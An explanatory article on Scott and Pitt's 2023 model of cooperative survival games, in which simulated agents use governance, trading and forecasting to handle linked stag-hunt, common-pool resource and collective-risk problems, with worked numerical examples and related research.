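# Scott and Pitt's Model of Self-Organising Mechanisms for Cooperative Survival

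## What a cooperative survival problem is and why Pitt studies it

In a cooperative survival game, a group faces a series of catastrophes, and no one survives unless everyone does. Matthew Scott and Jeremy Pitt of Imperial College London studied such a game in *Interdependent Self-Organizing Mechanisms for Cooperative Survival*, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2023. They asked whether the group can save itself by making its own rules and procedures, with no outside power directing it. Political economists have argued over this question since the 1960s, asking whether people who share a need will act together to meet it. Scott and Pitt used a method from computer science, simulating the group in a program.

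In this field, an agent is a simulated individual that makes its own decisions by programmed rules. A multi-agent simulation puts many agents into one artificial world, lets them act turn by turn and records what happens to the group. To cooperate, the agents need a self-organising mechanism, which is a procedure, such as an election, that they run themselves to coordinate their actions without outside control. The agents in the 2023 paper have three such mechanisms (governance, trading and forecasting) to use on three linked problems (a stag hunt, a shared resource and a collective-risk dilemma). The next section explains these mechanisms and problems.

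### Sensible today, extinct later

Scott, Dubied and Pitt (2022), in *Social Motives and Social Contracts in Cooperative Survival Games*, describe games in which looking after oneself appears rational in the short term, but the whole group dies out in the long term if every player always does so. The group needs what they call a critical mass, the smallest number of survivors with which it can keep going, because enough players must live through each round to gather what the next one requires. The phrase "no one survives unless everyone survives" is therefore slightly too strong for these games, since a group can usually lose some members and carry on. But it cannot keep losing them indefinitely, because each death makes the next more likely.

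*Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, a 2023 paper by Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues including Scott and Pitt, illustrates the trap with a game. Players start at the bottom of a pit with an enemy on every level, and in each turn a player fights, defends or cowers. The enemy dies if the fighters' combined attack exceeds its resilience X. If it survives, it deals damage equal to its strength Y minus the sum of the defenders' shields, and the players in the battle split that damage equally. A player who cowers avoids damage and recovers a little health and stamina, but if all N players cower, each of them takes Y/N damage. Cowering is therefore the safest move for any one player as long as the others fight, but it is ruinous as a general habit. The enemies also grow stronger on the way up, so a group that loses fighters low in the pit has fewer left to face the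 strongest enemies.

### Four parameters

Scott and Pitt use four parameters to describe the difficulty of a survival game and the group's means of meeting it. The island in the table is an illustration that does not come from their paper. A subgame is one of the separate decision problems that the agents must solve at the same time.

| Parameter | Meaning in the 2023 paper | On an island that storms strike |
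|---|---|---|
| Scale | The number of players | Twelve households live there |
| Uncertainty | How little the players know about when a catastrophe comes and how large it is | The islanders know the storm season, but neither the week nor the height of the water |
| Complexity | The number of subgames to solve at once | They must share a fishing ground and also build a sea wall, which makes two |
| Opportunity | The number of self-organising mechanisms available to the players | They can hold a vote and they can barter, which also makes two |

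"Complexity" here means the number of problems, so a single very difficult problem still has a complexity of one. In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, 2024), Scott and Pitt use the word differently, for the fit between a group's rules, the difficulty of its problem and its members' ability to use those rules. "Opportunity" means the number of tools available to a group, even if the group uses them badly. Scale is harder to classify as a help or a hindrance, because each extra household adds another pair of hands to work on the wall and another boat competing for fish.

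### Olson's argument and Ostrom's reply

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic statement of the pessimistic view of such groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested individuals will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small, or unless coercion "or some other special device" makes them. Olson was answering the common belief, recounted in Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), that people would form groups and act whenever they stood to gain jointly.

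Suppose one member gives up c to produce a benefit b, which all N members share equally. The group gains whenever b is larger than c, but the contributor gets back only b/N. For example, suppose a day's work on the island's sea wall saves the twelve households six days of repairs in total. A household that works for a day saves itself only half a day, so it stays at home. All twelve reason the same way, so nobody builds the wall, and each household misses the net gain of five days it would have had if all had worked a day. Olson's exception for small groups fits this arithmetic, since b/N grows as N shrinks.

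Survival stakes change this calculation if one more day of work would decide whether the wall holds. A household's own share of the benefit is then its life, so even a pure egoist would work. But a household seldom knows whether its day is the decisive one. When the size of the next storm is unknown, each household can hope that the wall is already high enough or fear that it is beyond saving, and either is a reason to stay at home.

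The biologist Garrett Hardin was similarly pessimistic about common-pool resources, which are shared stocks, such as fisheries, that are hard to close off and shrink as people use them. In Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", the users exhaust the stock although none of them wants that. Many readers concluded that only a central authority or private ownership could save it. Pitt and Diaconescu point out in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* that engineers of open computer networks can use neither remedy, because such networks have no central controller to impose it. A survival game has no central controller either, so its players can't rely on these remedies.

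Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how real communities managed shared resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) and the fieldwork around it, she found groups, including users of irrigation systems in Spain and forests in Japan, that had sustained theirs for generations by making rules and agreeing to follow them. Pitt takes the word "institution" from her to mean a set of rules that a group agrees on, can change, and uses to regulate its own behaviour. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), added laboratory evidence that merely letting people talk to each other reduced overharvesting, contrary to what game theory predicted.

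Some of the communities failed even though they had institutions. Ostrom therefore drew up eight design principles that characterised the institutions that lasted. Pitt and Diaconescu list them as clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, participation in rule-making by those affected, monitoring, proportionate sanctions, quick conflict resolution, freedom from being overruled by outsiders, and the nesting of small systems within larger ones. Their wording of the second principle omits the balance between benefits and costs. In the table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, in *Ecology and Society*, that principle makes what a member may take depend also on the labour, materials or money that the rules require.

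Some of these matter more than others for a group under repeated threat. The group is already free from outside authority, since there is nobody outside it. Rules that suit local conditions matter a great deal, because a catastrophe can change those conditions suddenly, and the group can adapt only if its members have the power to amend the rules they agreed. Sanctions are especially difficult because a group that excludes a member for shirking loses help it may need later.

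Blackledge and colleagues used their pit to study this difficulty. Ninety agents, thirty each of a selfless, a collective and a selfish type, tried to climb sixty levels. An agent that broke the group's agreement on when to fight could lose its share of the captured weapons and potions for some number of levels. When the penalty was fixed and new leaders kept enforcing their predecessors' penalties, the groups climbed highest with an exclusion of four levels. With shorter exclusions, shirkers took swords they never used, while longer ones left too few agents with swords. When each repeat offence added one level to the penalty, the groups did better as the maximum rose to about five levels, and their performance then held steady at higher maximums.

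Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions are the optimal strategy, but their curves do not support so strong a claim. All the schemes did equally well at the best sanction length, and a scheme that was more lenient towards weak players did best at short lengths. The advantage of graduated sanctions is that a group can set the maximum length far too high without harm. This is valuable to a group facing extinction because it cannot run several trials to find the right length.

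In a separate article of the same year, Ostrom (2000) noted that creating rules to induce contributions is itself a second-order collective problem, because everyone gains from a good rule but would rather someone else drafted and policed it. Powers, Ekárt and Lewis raise the same problem in *Modelling enduring institutions* by asking when members will put effort into maintaining their institution. Ostrom responded by dropping the assumption that all people are alike. She assumed that there were "conditional cooperators" and "willing punishers" as well as "rational egoists", and used an evolutionary model to explain how these types could survive in one population. Olson's conclusion follows for the egoists, but how far it holds for a real group depends on who is in it and what the members can learn about each other's past conduct.

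### The programme at Imperial College

Pitt heads the Self-Governing Systems Lab at Imperial College London, whose stated goal is to develop algorithmic theories of successful collective action, for the sake of sustainability, distributive justice and legitimate governance. To do this, the researchers take a theory from the social sciences, restate it in formal logic, and turn the logic into a program that software agents can run. According to Imperial's description of Pitt's textbook, *Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems*, the members of such a system make up and agree on their own rules, and can modify them "on the fly". Much of the purpose is practical; Pitt and Diaconescu, for example, describe neighbouring houses with solar panels or small wind turbines that pool their electricity and divide it by an agreed procedure.

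Pitt and Diaconescu describe an early experiment on sustainability by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis. The three wrote the first six of Ostrom's principles as logical axioms and switched them on one after another in a simulated resource-sharing system. The more principles were active, the better the agents sustained the resource and the more members the institution kept.

A later experiment was about distributive justice. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had listed seven grounds on which people claim a share, including need, effort and equality, and had argued that none is adequate alone. Pitt, Busquets and MacBeth ranked the claimants separately on each ground, merged the rankings by a points vote, and let the agents decide how much each ground should count. A single distribution could be very unequal, but over repeated distributions the shares evened out more than they did under rationing,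 queuing or random assignment.

On governance, Scott and colleagues (2024) measured how much the power to change a rule can help agents survive. Their agents ride many-seated bicycles in search of boxes of energy, under a rule that limits how far away a target may be. With two and a half boxes per agent, agents that could amend the limit survived about eighty rounds on average, compared with about forty for those that could not. With no boxes, both lasted about twenty. But the programmers had decided in advance that a hungry agent would propose a limit five per cent wider, which happened to be the right remedy. The experiment therefore leaves open whether agents would find a good amendment by themselves.

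In their 2022 paper, Scott and colleagues wrote that dealing with climate change can be seen as a cooperative survival game on a planetary scale, with nation states as the players. The comparison fits in that no world government can compel the players, and each must bear the burden of restraint now while the benefit comes later and to all. It is weaker on the defining condition, that players survive or perish together, because climate damage falls unevenly and a rich state may expect to outlast a poor one. The comparison explains why Scott and colleagues care about such games, but their simulation is set in a tower of prisoners and does not model the climate. Ostrom, who also turned to climate late in her career, would have included more players than nation states. According to Future Earth's *In the face of a looming climate crisis, the late Elinor Ostrom gives me hope*, she warned in 2009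 against waiting for "the big guys" to decide and looked to local and regional efforts as well.

### What a simulation can establish

A simulation of this kind can prove that certain rules are sufficient for survival. If agents with specified habits reliably survive in a specified world under a specified procedure, then survival under those conditions does not require an outside authority. One working example is therefore a serious objection to Olson or Hardin, if their arguments are read as claims about what is possible. The experimenter can also change one rule, keep everything else the same and repeat the disaster thirty times, which would be impossible with a real village.

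A simulation cannot prove that people would behave as its agents do. Pitt and Diaconescu say that their programs are not meant to model how human societies work. Success under one set of rules also does not prove that those rules are necessary, since others might have worked as well. The results also depend heavily on what the programmer has built in. For example, the agents in the 2022 tower simulation keep every agreement they sign because the code makes them honest, so the simulation can test whether an agreement is a good one but not whether anyone would keep it.

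The pit, the bicycles and the tower have only software agents in them, so they can't provide evidence about people. *Dying to cooperate*, a study of how harsh environments affect human collaboration, combines a simulated stag hunt with mathematical analysis and an experiment in which people decide in real time whether to cooperate. The paper's stated reason is that each method suits a slightly different question, and that the argument is more persuasive where the answers converge.

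## How the model is built: three linked problems and three mechanisms

Scott and Pitt built their 2023 simulation from three games that theorists usually study one at a time. In the stag hunt, players decide whether to join a risky joint effort. In the common-pool resource game, they decide how much to take from a shared stock. In the collective-risk dilemma, they decide how much to contribute to preventing a disaster. The agents face all three at once, so a bad result in one changes the stakes in the others. A made-up village of six players can illustrate each game, though its numbers do not come from the paper.

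### The stag hunt

The game is named after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origins of Inequality* (1755), which the Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* retells. In the story, early hunters stalk a stag together until one of them breaks cover to catch a hare, caring little that the others lose their prey.

In the two-player version, both players choose at the same time whether to hunt a hare or the stag. Either player can catch a hare alone, for a payoff of 3. Catching the stag takes both players and gives each of them 4, while a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff.

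| | B hunts the stag | B hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts the stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts a hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. This game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives both players more. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from hares. If B hunts the stag with probability q, A expects 4q from joining in and 3 from hunting hares, so A should join only if q is above three quarters.

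*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which applies the game to groups that drive predators off a carcass, attributes the risk-dominance of the hare to a lack of trust. By the usual definition, however, risk-dominance depends only on the payoffs. If the stag gave each hunter 8, A would need only a three-in-eight chance of B's help, and the stag would be risk-dominant. Trust matters because it raises q. With the original payoffs, stag hunting spreads through a population if more than three quarters of its members hunt the stag, because they then do better than hare hunters, and it dies out below that share.

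Fear tempts players in this game to leave the group. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) contrasts the game with the prisoner's dilemma, where greed is also a motive because betraying a loyal partner brings the highest payoff. In a stag hunt, a player who is sure the others will stay has no reason to leave. Rousseau's hunter left companions who were still at their posts, so the story fits the game only if he doubted that they would stay or that the stag would come.

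*Escaping the State of Nature* also quotes David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a shared meadow but that a thousand people could not. The stag hunt shows the same difficulty if catching the stag takes all six villagers and the payoffs stay the same. If a villager thinks each of the other five will turn up independently with probability q, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if q⁵ exceeds three quarters, so q must be above about 94 per cent. With a thousand hunters, q must be above about 99.97 per cent.

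In a catastrophe, a hunter who chooses the hare can still starve, because the meal is certain but small. In the models of *Dying to cooperate*, only cooperative foragers survived the harshest environments, although failed coordination put them at a disadvantage in mild ones. Once agents could tell each other what they meant to hunt, the cooperators did better than the solo hunters in almost every setting. The human participants also favoured the riskier, more rewarding option when starvation was close.

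### The common-pool resource

Suppose the village fishes a lake that can hold 120 tonnes of fish. Whatever the villagers leave in the water grows by a quarter before the next round, up to that limit. They can take 24 tonnes (4 tonnes each) every round forever, because the remaining 96 tonnes grow back to 120.

If each villager takes 8 tonnes, the first catch of 48 leaves 72, which grow to 90. A second catch of that size leaves 42, which grow to 52.5, and a third leaves 4.5. By the fourth round the lake holds under 6 tonnes, which is less than one tonne per villager.

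The temptation here is greed, which can affect even a villager who trusts the others completely. If five villagers take 4 tonnes each and the sixth takes 8, the lake recovers to 115 tonnes instead of 120. The sixth villager gains 4 tonnes, while all six share the 5-tonne loss, at about 0.8 tonnes each.

Restraint also takes seven rounds to produce a larger total catch. Over the first six, a villager in the restrained village catches 24 tonnes, slightly less than the 24.9 that each villager gets by emptying the lake. If the villagers expect a flood to destroy them before the seventh round, they have little reason to spare the fish.

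Scott and colleagues point out that agents in the bicycle model might grab what they can if they have no agreed rule for dividing the stock. This adds a further problem, a hawk-dove game, in which two players who both fight for a prize do worse than if one of them gives way.

### The collective-risk dilemma

In a collective-risk dilemma, the players must jointly pay a fixed sum to avoid a probable loss. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), with real money and student volunteers. Each of six players began with 40 euros and gave 0, 2 or 4 euros in each of ten rounds. If the group had paid in 120 euros by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone lost their remaining money with probability p, and nobody got their contributions back.

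A player who gives the fair share of 20 euros has 20 left. A player who gives nothing in a group that misses the target keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Suppose the other five have given 100 between them, so the group reaches the target only if the last player gives 20. Giving it leaves that player 20 for certain, which is more than 40(1 − p) only if p is above one half. If the gap is d rather than 20, closing it is worthwhile when d is less than 40p. A player should therefore be willing to give almost 36 euros to close the gap when the risk p is 90 per cent, but less than 4 when it is 10 per cent.

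| Risk of loss | Left after paying a fair share, target met | Average left after giving nothing, target missed | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at low risk are what we would expect from calculating players. The failures at 90 per cent risk are more troubling, because success was worth five times as much as giving nothing, yet half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly. Selfishness alone is a poor explanation for groups that paid nearly the whole sum and lost it. Players who hold back early, hoping others will make up the difference, can leave a gap that nobody is willing or able to close at the end.

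The game combines the temptations of the other two. No player can raise 120 euros alone, so giving is a waste if nobody else gives, just as it is a waste to hunt a stag alone. But once the others have covered the target, a player does best by paying nothing and keeping all 40 euros. *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (2014) describes individuals in this game as best off contributing nothing. That is true of a player whose payment cannot change the outcome, but a player who holds the deciding share does better to pay when the risk is high.

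### How the three games are entangled

In their abstract, Scott and Pitt describe survival as depending on the extraction, distribution and investment of resources. The three games match these tasks in that order. What the players hunt goes into the pool, the pool supplies the resources for protection, and if protection fails, fewer hunters remain for the next round.

The arithmetic of the collective-risk dilemma shows how tightly this links the games. If N players each hold e units and the target is T, a fair share is T/N. Contributing that share is better than accepting the risk p when T/N is less than pe, or equivalently when p is greater than T/(Ne), the target divided by the group's total holdings.

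For six players with 40 units each and a target of 120, contributing makes sense only if the risk of disaster is above 50 per cent. If a poor hunt or an overfished lake cuts each player's holding to 30, this threshold rises to two thirds. Deaths also raise it, to 60 per cent for five players with 40 units each and 75 per cent for four. Three players would have to contribute everything they own, so they gain nothing by contributing even if disaster is certain. The critical mass in this example is therefore four, although the rules don't specify that number.

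*Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* links two of the games directly by drawing each player's endowment from a common pool. In the model, cooperation declined when common resources were too abundant. The sums above suggest that a full pool would make players more generous, but they assume that every player's contribution is decisive, so they do not apply to players who can leave contributing to others. A good harvest can therefore weaken a village's defences, at least if the village cannot make its members contribute their share.

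The bicycle model has similarly linked problems. Pedalling uses up energy, so each rider does best by resting while the others work. If everybody rests, the bicycle doesn't move, and either the threat catches it or rival bicycles take the boxes of energy first. Riders who reach a box must divide its contents, which determines who has enough energy to pedal in the next round.

### Governance, trading and forecasting

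Scott and Pitt's abstract names the three mechanisms but does not set out their algorithms. The table gives the general form of each mechanism and the subgame it seems best suited to help.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What the players decide | What comes out | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The players' preferences and the state of the pool | Which rule to adopt, and who enforces it | Payments, limits on use and penalties | The common-pool resource and the collective-risk dilemma |
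| Trading | What each player can spare and what each lacks | Whether to accept an offer | An exchange or a loan | The stag hunt, by softening the cost of a failed hunt |
| Forecasting | The dates and sizes of past catastrophes | How much weight to give each piece of evidence | An estimate of when the next one comes and how large it is | The collective-risk dilemma |

The bicycle model represents **governance** in more detail. Its agents may appoint a leader or decide by majority, and if they vote, they must first choose a voting method, which can matter as much as the votes. Suppose the villagers are choosing a fishing limit of 8, 4 or 2 tonnes each. Three of them prefer 8, then 4, then 2. Two prefer 2, then 4, then 8, and the last prefers 4, then 2, then 8. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, the limit of 8 wins with three votes and the lake is empty within four rounds.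 A Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The limit of 4 then wins with seven points, against six for 8 and five for 2, and the fish do not run out.

Once the agents agree on a rule, the program stores it as numbers. For example, a limit of 4 tonnes on a catch c becomes c − 4 ≤ 0, and the program keeps the coefficients 1 and −4. The agents amend the rule by changing a number. The program can stack several rules into one matrix and check a proposed action against all of them at once.

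Scott and colleagues chose rules agreed in advance because debate is slow. Their simulations ran for 100 iterations of 100 rounds each, so a group that debated even one matter in every round would hold 10,000 debates, compared with 100 if it agreed on its rules at the start of each iteration. But a rule agreed in advance may not suit the emergency that arises. They left comparing such rules with full debate to future work, so it remains unclear how much worse the quicker decisions are.

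Governance also fails when members break the rules unseen. The riders cannot observe how hard the others pedal, so they need audits, and must choose between audits that use few resources but seldom catch a shirker and audits that use more but usually do. The auditor may shirk too. *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (2018) adds such checks to a collective-risk game and finds that cooperation can jump as conditions change. A group that tightened its monitoring gradually might see no benefit for a long time and give up just before the jump.

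Another danger arises when a group agrees to let one leader decide during an emergency. This saves time, but the group then needs a way to take the power back. Scott and colleagues warn that the arrangement can continue after the crisis ends, or that there may have been no crisis to begin with. If catastrophes keep happening, the leader can always use the next one to justify staying in power.

**Trading** moves resources from players who can spare them to players who need them to survive. This makes the stag hunt less risky, because a hunter who catches nothing can borrow food. In a survival game, the lender also has a reason to lend besides repayment. If one of six players dies, each survivor's fair share of a target of 120 rises from 20 to 24. Each of the five could therefore give up to 4 units to keep the sixth alive without being worse off, provided the sixth then contributed a fair share.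 Each would still prefer that the other four give, so the loan is itself a small collective problem.

Trade cannot create food, and it is least useful when a catastrophe leaves everybody short at once. It can also undermine the fishing limit, because a villager can eat only so much fish, but being able to sell the surplus to the others makes taking 8 tonnes more attractive.

Players use **forecasting** to estimate how much protection they need and how soon. In the 2022 tower simulation by Scott and colleagues, the program moves agents to new floors at an interval they do not know, and each agent estimates it by averaging all the intervals so far. This very simple method works well because the interval is constant. If storms struck the village after gaps of three, five and four rounds, the average would be four. If instead every round had a one-in-four chance of a storm, the average would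 be just as accurate, but it would not help players predict when the next storm would come, because a storm would be as likely in the round after the last one as in any other.

The average of past storms is also a poor guide to how large a wall to build. If the last three storms required walls costing 90, 120 and 150 units, a wall built for the average would have failed against one of them. Building for the worst costs 150 and raises the minimum risk that justifies the expense from 50 to 62.5 per cent, so a more cautious forecast makes it harder to persuade people to pay. Small errors in the forecast of risk matter most near that threshold. If the true risk is 55 per cent and the forecast is 45, six players facing a target of 120 will wrongly conclude that the wall is not worth building. If the group pools its members' estimates, a member who would rather not pay has a reason to report a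 low estimate.

### One full round

The following example round uses invented numbers. The six villagers start with 30 units in a common store. Each needs to eat 10 units to live. If at least four villagers hunt a stag, it yields 120 units, which the hunters share. A hare yields 12 units.

| Step | What happens | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The villagers average the past gaps and expect a storm this round. A wall will cost 60. | 30 |
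| Hunt | Five hunt the stag and get 24 each. The sixth loses confidence and catches a hare for 12. | 30 |
| Levy | Under a rule they voted for, all pay a third of their catch: 8 from each stag hunter and 4 from the hare hunter. | 74 |
| Trade | The hare hunter has 8 left, too little to live on, and borrows 2 from a neighbour against 3 next round. | 74 |
| Meal | Everyone eats 10. | 74 |
| Protection | The store pays for the wall. | 14 |
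| Storm | The storm comes and the wall holds. | 14 |

All six survive, but with little to spare. If one villager had quietly taken 20 units from the store before the building began, the remaining 54 would not have been enough for the wall, and the storm might have killed two people. The four survivors could then have caught a stag only if they all joined the hunt, and each would have had to contribute 15 units to the next wall instead of 10.

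A failed hunt does damage sooner. If three villagers had chased hares, the other three would have missed the stag and come home with nothing. The hare hunters would have caught 36 units, put 12 into the store, bringing it to 42, and kept the other 24. Trading could redistribute those 24 units, but they would keep only two people alive. The village would have 66 units in total, enough for six meals or for the wall, but not both.

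## What the experiments found and how to read them

In their abstract, Scott and Pitt state three findings in general terms. A group needs a critical mass of survivors to keep going. As uncertainty and complexity increase, it needs more self-organising mechanisms. The mechanisms also affect one another, sometimes harmfully and sometimes by reinforcing each other. They describe the first two findings as perhaps expected and the third as less so. Simple examples with invented numbers show how each result can arise, and other researchers' models and experiments help us judge how widely it applies.

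### The critical mass

Suppose a stag hunt needs at least four hunters. Each hunter gets 4 if enough players join and nothing otherwise, while a player who stays out always gets 2.5. Each of the other players joins with probability 0.8. The last column of the table gives the joining probability above which hunting yields more on average than staying out.

| Players alive | Chance that enough others join | Expected payoff from hunting | Probability of joining needed |
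|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 3.77 | 57% |
| 5 | 82% | 3.28 | 68% |
| 4 | 51% | 2.05 | 85% |

Four players could still catch the stag, but each expects to gain more by staying out, so the hunt collapses. The critical mass is therefore five, one more than the hunt requires. More trust would lower it to four, since four players would still hunt if each were at least 86 per cent sure of the others.

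The critical mass also depends on the safe reward for staying out of the hunt. If that reward is 2, four players are enough. If it is 3.5, the hunt needs all six, so one death ends it. Only then is it literally true that no one survives unless everyone does. With a smaller safe reward, the hunt can continue after one or two deaths.

Repeated catastrophes soon use up any spare members. If each of six players has a 5 per cent chance of dying in every round and nobody joins, the group falls below five after about eight rounds on average. But whether the group needs all six players or only five still affects how they should treat each other. If any death dooms the group, even a selfish player has reason to rescue anyone in danger, whereas if five are enough, the players can argue about who should contribute to a rescue, or whether to attempt it.

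The collapse also depends on the agents' goal. If a player needs 3 units to live, staying out of the hunt means certain death, while hunting with three others gives a 51 per cent chance of a meal. Agents programmed to maximise their average payoff would abandon the hunt, but agents programmed to stay alive would continue it.

### Why uncertainty calls for more mechanisms

In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) studied how quickly risk must fall as people contribute for them to keep contributing. In the usual collective-risk dilemma, the risk drops all at once when the group reaches its target, so one player's contribution can decide the outcome. If the risk falls gradually, each unit contributed makes only a small difference.

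Suppose d players with equal holdings each contribute a share x of what they own, and q(x) is their chance of avoiding the loss. No player gains from a small change in contribution when

q′(x) / q(x) = d / (1 − x).

The left side is the proportional improvement in the chance of survival from contributing slightly more. The right side grows with d, so a larger group needs a steeper curve. If the chance of survival rises in a straight line from zero to one, then q(x) = x and the solution is x = 1/(d + 1). Six players would each give a seventh of their holdings, although the group would do best if each gave half.

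Uncertainty about the size of a storm flattens the curve in the same way. Suppose six villagers hold 40 units each and lose everything if their wall is smaller than the storm. If every size from 0 to 240 is equally likely, each unit they add to the wall raises their chance of survival by only 1/240. The table compares selfish villagers' contributions with a compulsory levy set at the best level for the group.

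| Possible size of the storm | Voluntary contributions | Compulsory levy |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 120 | 20 each, certain survival | 20 each, certain survival |
| 90 to 150 | 18.6 each, 36% chance | 25 each, certain survival |
| 0 to 240 | 5.7 each, 14% chance | 20 each, 50% chance |

The villagers can manage without a levy if they know the storm's size. With almost no information about it, they have an even chance of survival if there is a levy. A forecast that narrows the range to between 90 and 150 gives them a 36 per cent chance without a levy and certain survival with one. More uncertainty therefore requires more mechanisms in this example, as Scott and Pitt found in theirs. The figures for voluntary giving are also optimistic, because when the storm is certain to be at least 90, it is equally stable for everyone to give nothing.

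Complexity calls for more mechanisms because a storm forecast does nothing to stop overfishing. But the number of mechanisms is a crude measure. A group can have any of eight combinations of governance, trading and forecasting, including none. Governance is in one of the three combinations with a single mechanism and two of the three pairs, so groups with two mechanisms might do better because they are more likely to have governance. Separating the effects would require testing all eight combinations against each of the seven possible sets of subgames, or 56 settings, before varying the scale or the uncertainty. Even then, one well-designed mechanism might be as effective as two poor ones.

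### What people do when they don't know the deadline

Evidence from human players only partly supports the finding. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated Milinski's game at the 90 per cent risk, with the same target of 120 but no mention of the climate. They varied what the players knew about the game's length. Some groups knew it would last ten rounds. For others, it had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth, and for the rest, a one-in-five chance from the sixth. All three versions lasted ten rounds on average, and the players knew this.

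Eight of the twelve groups with a fixed deadline reached the target. Groups with a slightly uncertain deadline did about as well, and those with a very uncertain one did worse. Players contributed earlier when the deadline was less certain, but reaching the target by the sixth round would have taken 20 units a round out of a possible 24, compared with 12 a round when ten rounds were guaranteed. The drop in success is weak evidence that uncertainty hurts groups, since each version had only 12 to 15 of them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues write that success did not change significantly with uncertainty.

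Behaviour changed more clearly. In the successful groups with uncertain deadlines, players raised or lowered their contributions after the others had done the same. Contributions also became more unequal. The players had no votes, trade or shared forecasts, so reciprocity may have served as their mechanism for cooperating. But some groups may simply have begun generously, which gave their members something to reciprocate.

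A theoretical study, *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013), also found that having several rounds in which to respond to others raised the chance of success when the risk was intermediate, especially in larger groups. An early catastrophe takes away some of those rounds.

Uncertainty about the target has a different effect. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, found that simulated groups succeeded less often when the target was uncertain, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this uncertainty made people less willing to contribute. Scott and Pitt's "uncertainty" covers both kinds. Varying them together could hide opposite effects, because an unknown date can make people contribute sooner while an unknown target size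 makes them contribute less.

### How mechanisms harm or help each other

A poor forecast can make a working government dangerous. Suppose six villagers hold 30 units each and a storm of 100 is coming. Two live by the shore and expect a storm of 90, while the four inland expect 45. The village averages the six estimates to get 60, and the government collects 10 units from each villager for a wall. The wall absorbs 60 units of the storm, and the remaining 40 destroy everything the two shore villagers have left and kill them.

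The four survivors then move their estimates halfway towards 100, which makes the next forecast 72.5. It would have been 80 if the shore villagers had lived and done the same. The next levy is also harder to collect, because a wall of 72.5 requires about 18 of the 20 units each of the four households has left, whereas six households would each contribute about 12. If the first forecast had been correct, the village would have had the same 80 units left, but six people would have been alive instead of four.

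The village did worse with forecasting than it could have done with governance alone. If the government had ignored the forecast and always taken half of everyone's holdings, it would have collected 90 units. The storm would have done only 10 units of damage, and nobody would have had to die.

The same mechanisms can also support each other. Suppose the villagers know only that a storm will be between 90 and 150, so they plan a wall for 150. They use 6 units of the levy to pay a lookout, whose measurements narrow the range to between 110 and 130. A safe wall then costs 20 units less, a net saving of 14. The village lends 10 of these to a hunter who caught nothing and would otherwise have starved. With the hunter alive to share the cost, each villager pays about 22 units for the next wall instead of 26. Lower levies are easier to collect, so the village can keep paying the lookout. If it stopped,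 safe walls would cost more, the village would have less to lend to hunters who caught nothing, and levies would rise as villagers starved.

Blackledge and colleagues describe a harmful loop of this kind in their pit game. An excluded agent gets no potions, so it can recover only by cowering, which may get it excluded again. When elections allowed new leaders to drop their predecessors' penalties, long exclusions did less damage, and the best fixed length fell from four levels to two. Blackledge and colleagues suggest that elections cut long exclusions short, so that a seven-level exclusion might end after three. This would explain the reduced damage, but not why the best length fell. If elections shorten penalties, leaders should need to set longer ones to get the same effect.

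Enforcement can also go wrong when a group misreads its environment. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, warn that users who punish a single breach by ending cooperation for good may mistake a natural fall in the yield for cheating. A village could end its fishing agreement because a cold spring reduced the catch, whereas graduated sanctions would give it time to discover the mistake.

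### When the danger responds to behaviour

Other researchers have studied such loops with equations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, let the risk r rise when few people cooperate and fall when many do. Players meet in groups of N, and each group needs M contributors. Each player starts with b and can contribute c. If x is the share of the population that contributes, this share grows when

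C(N − 1, M − 1) · x^(M−1) · (1 − x)^(N−M) · r · b > c.

The part before r is the probability that exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute, in which case one more contribution decides the outcome. Contributing is worthwhile when that probability times the expected loss the contribution would prevent exceeds the cost.

In one of Scott and Pitt's examples, groups of six need three contributors, contributing costs a tenth of a player's endowment, and the risk of loss rises whenever fewer than two thirds of the population contribute. A population that starts with 40 per cent contributors and a 30 per cent risk settles at two thirds contributors and a risk of about 61 per cent. If both start at 10 per cent, the population ends with no contributors and certain loss, an outcome that is always stable in the model. Even when loss is certain, contributions die out if fewer than about 12 per cent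 of the population contribute, because one player's contribution then so rarely brings a group up to the three it needs.

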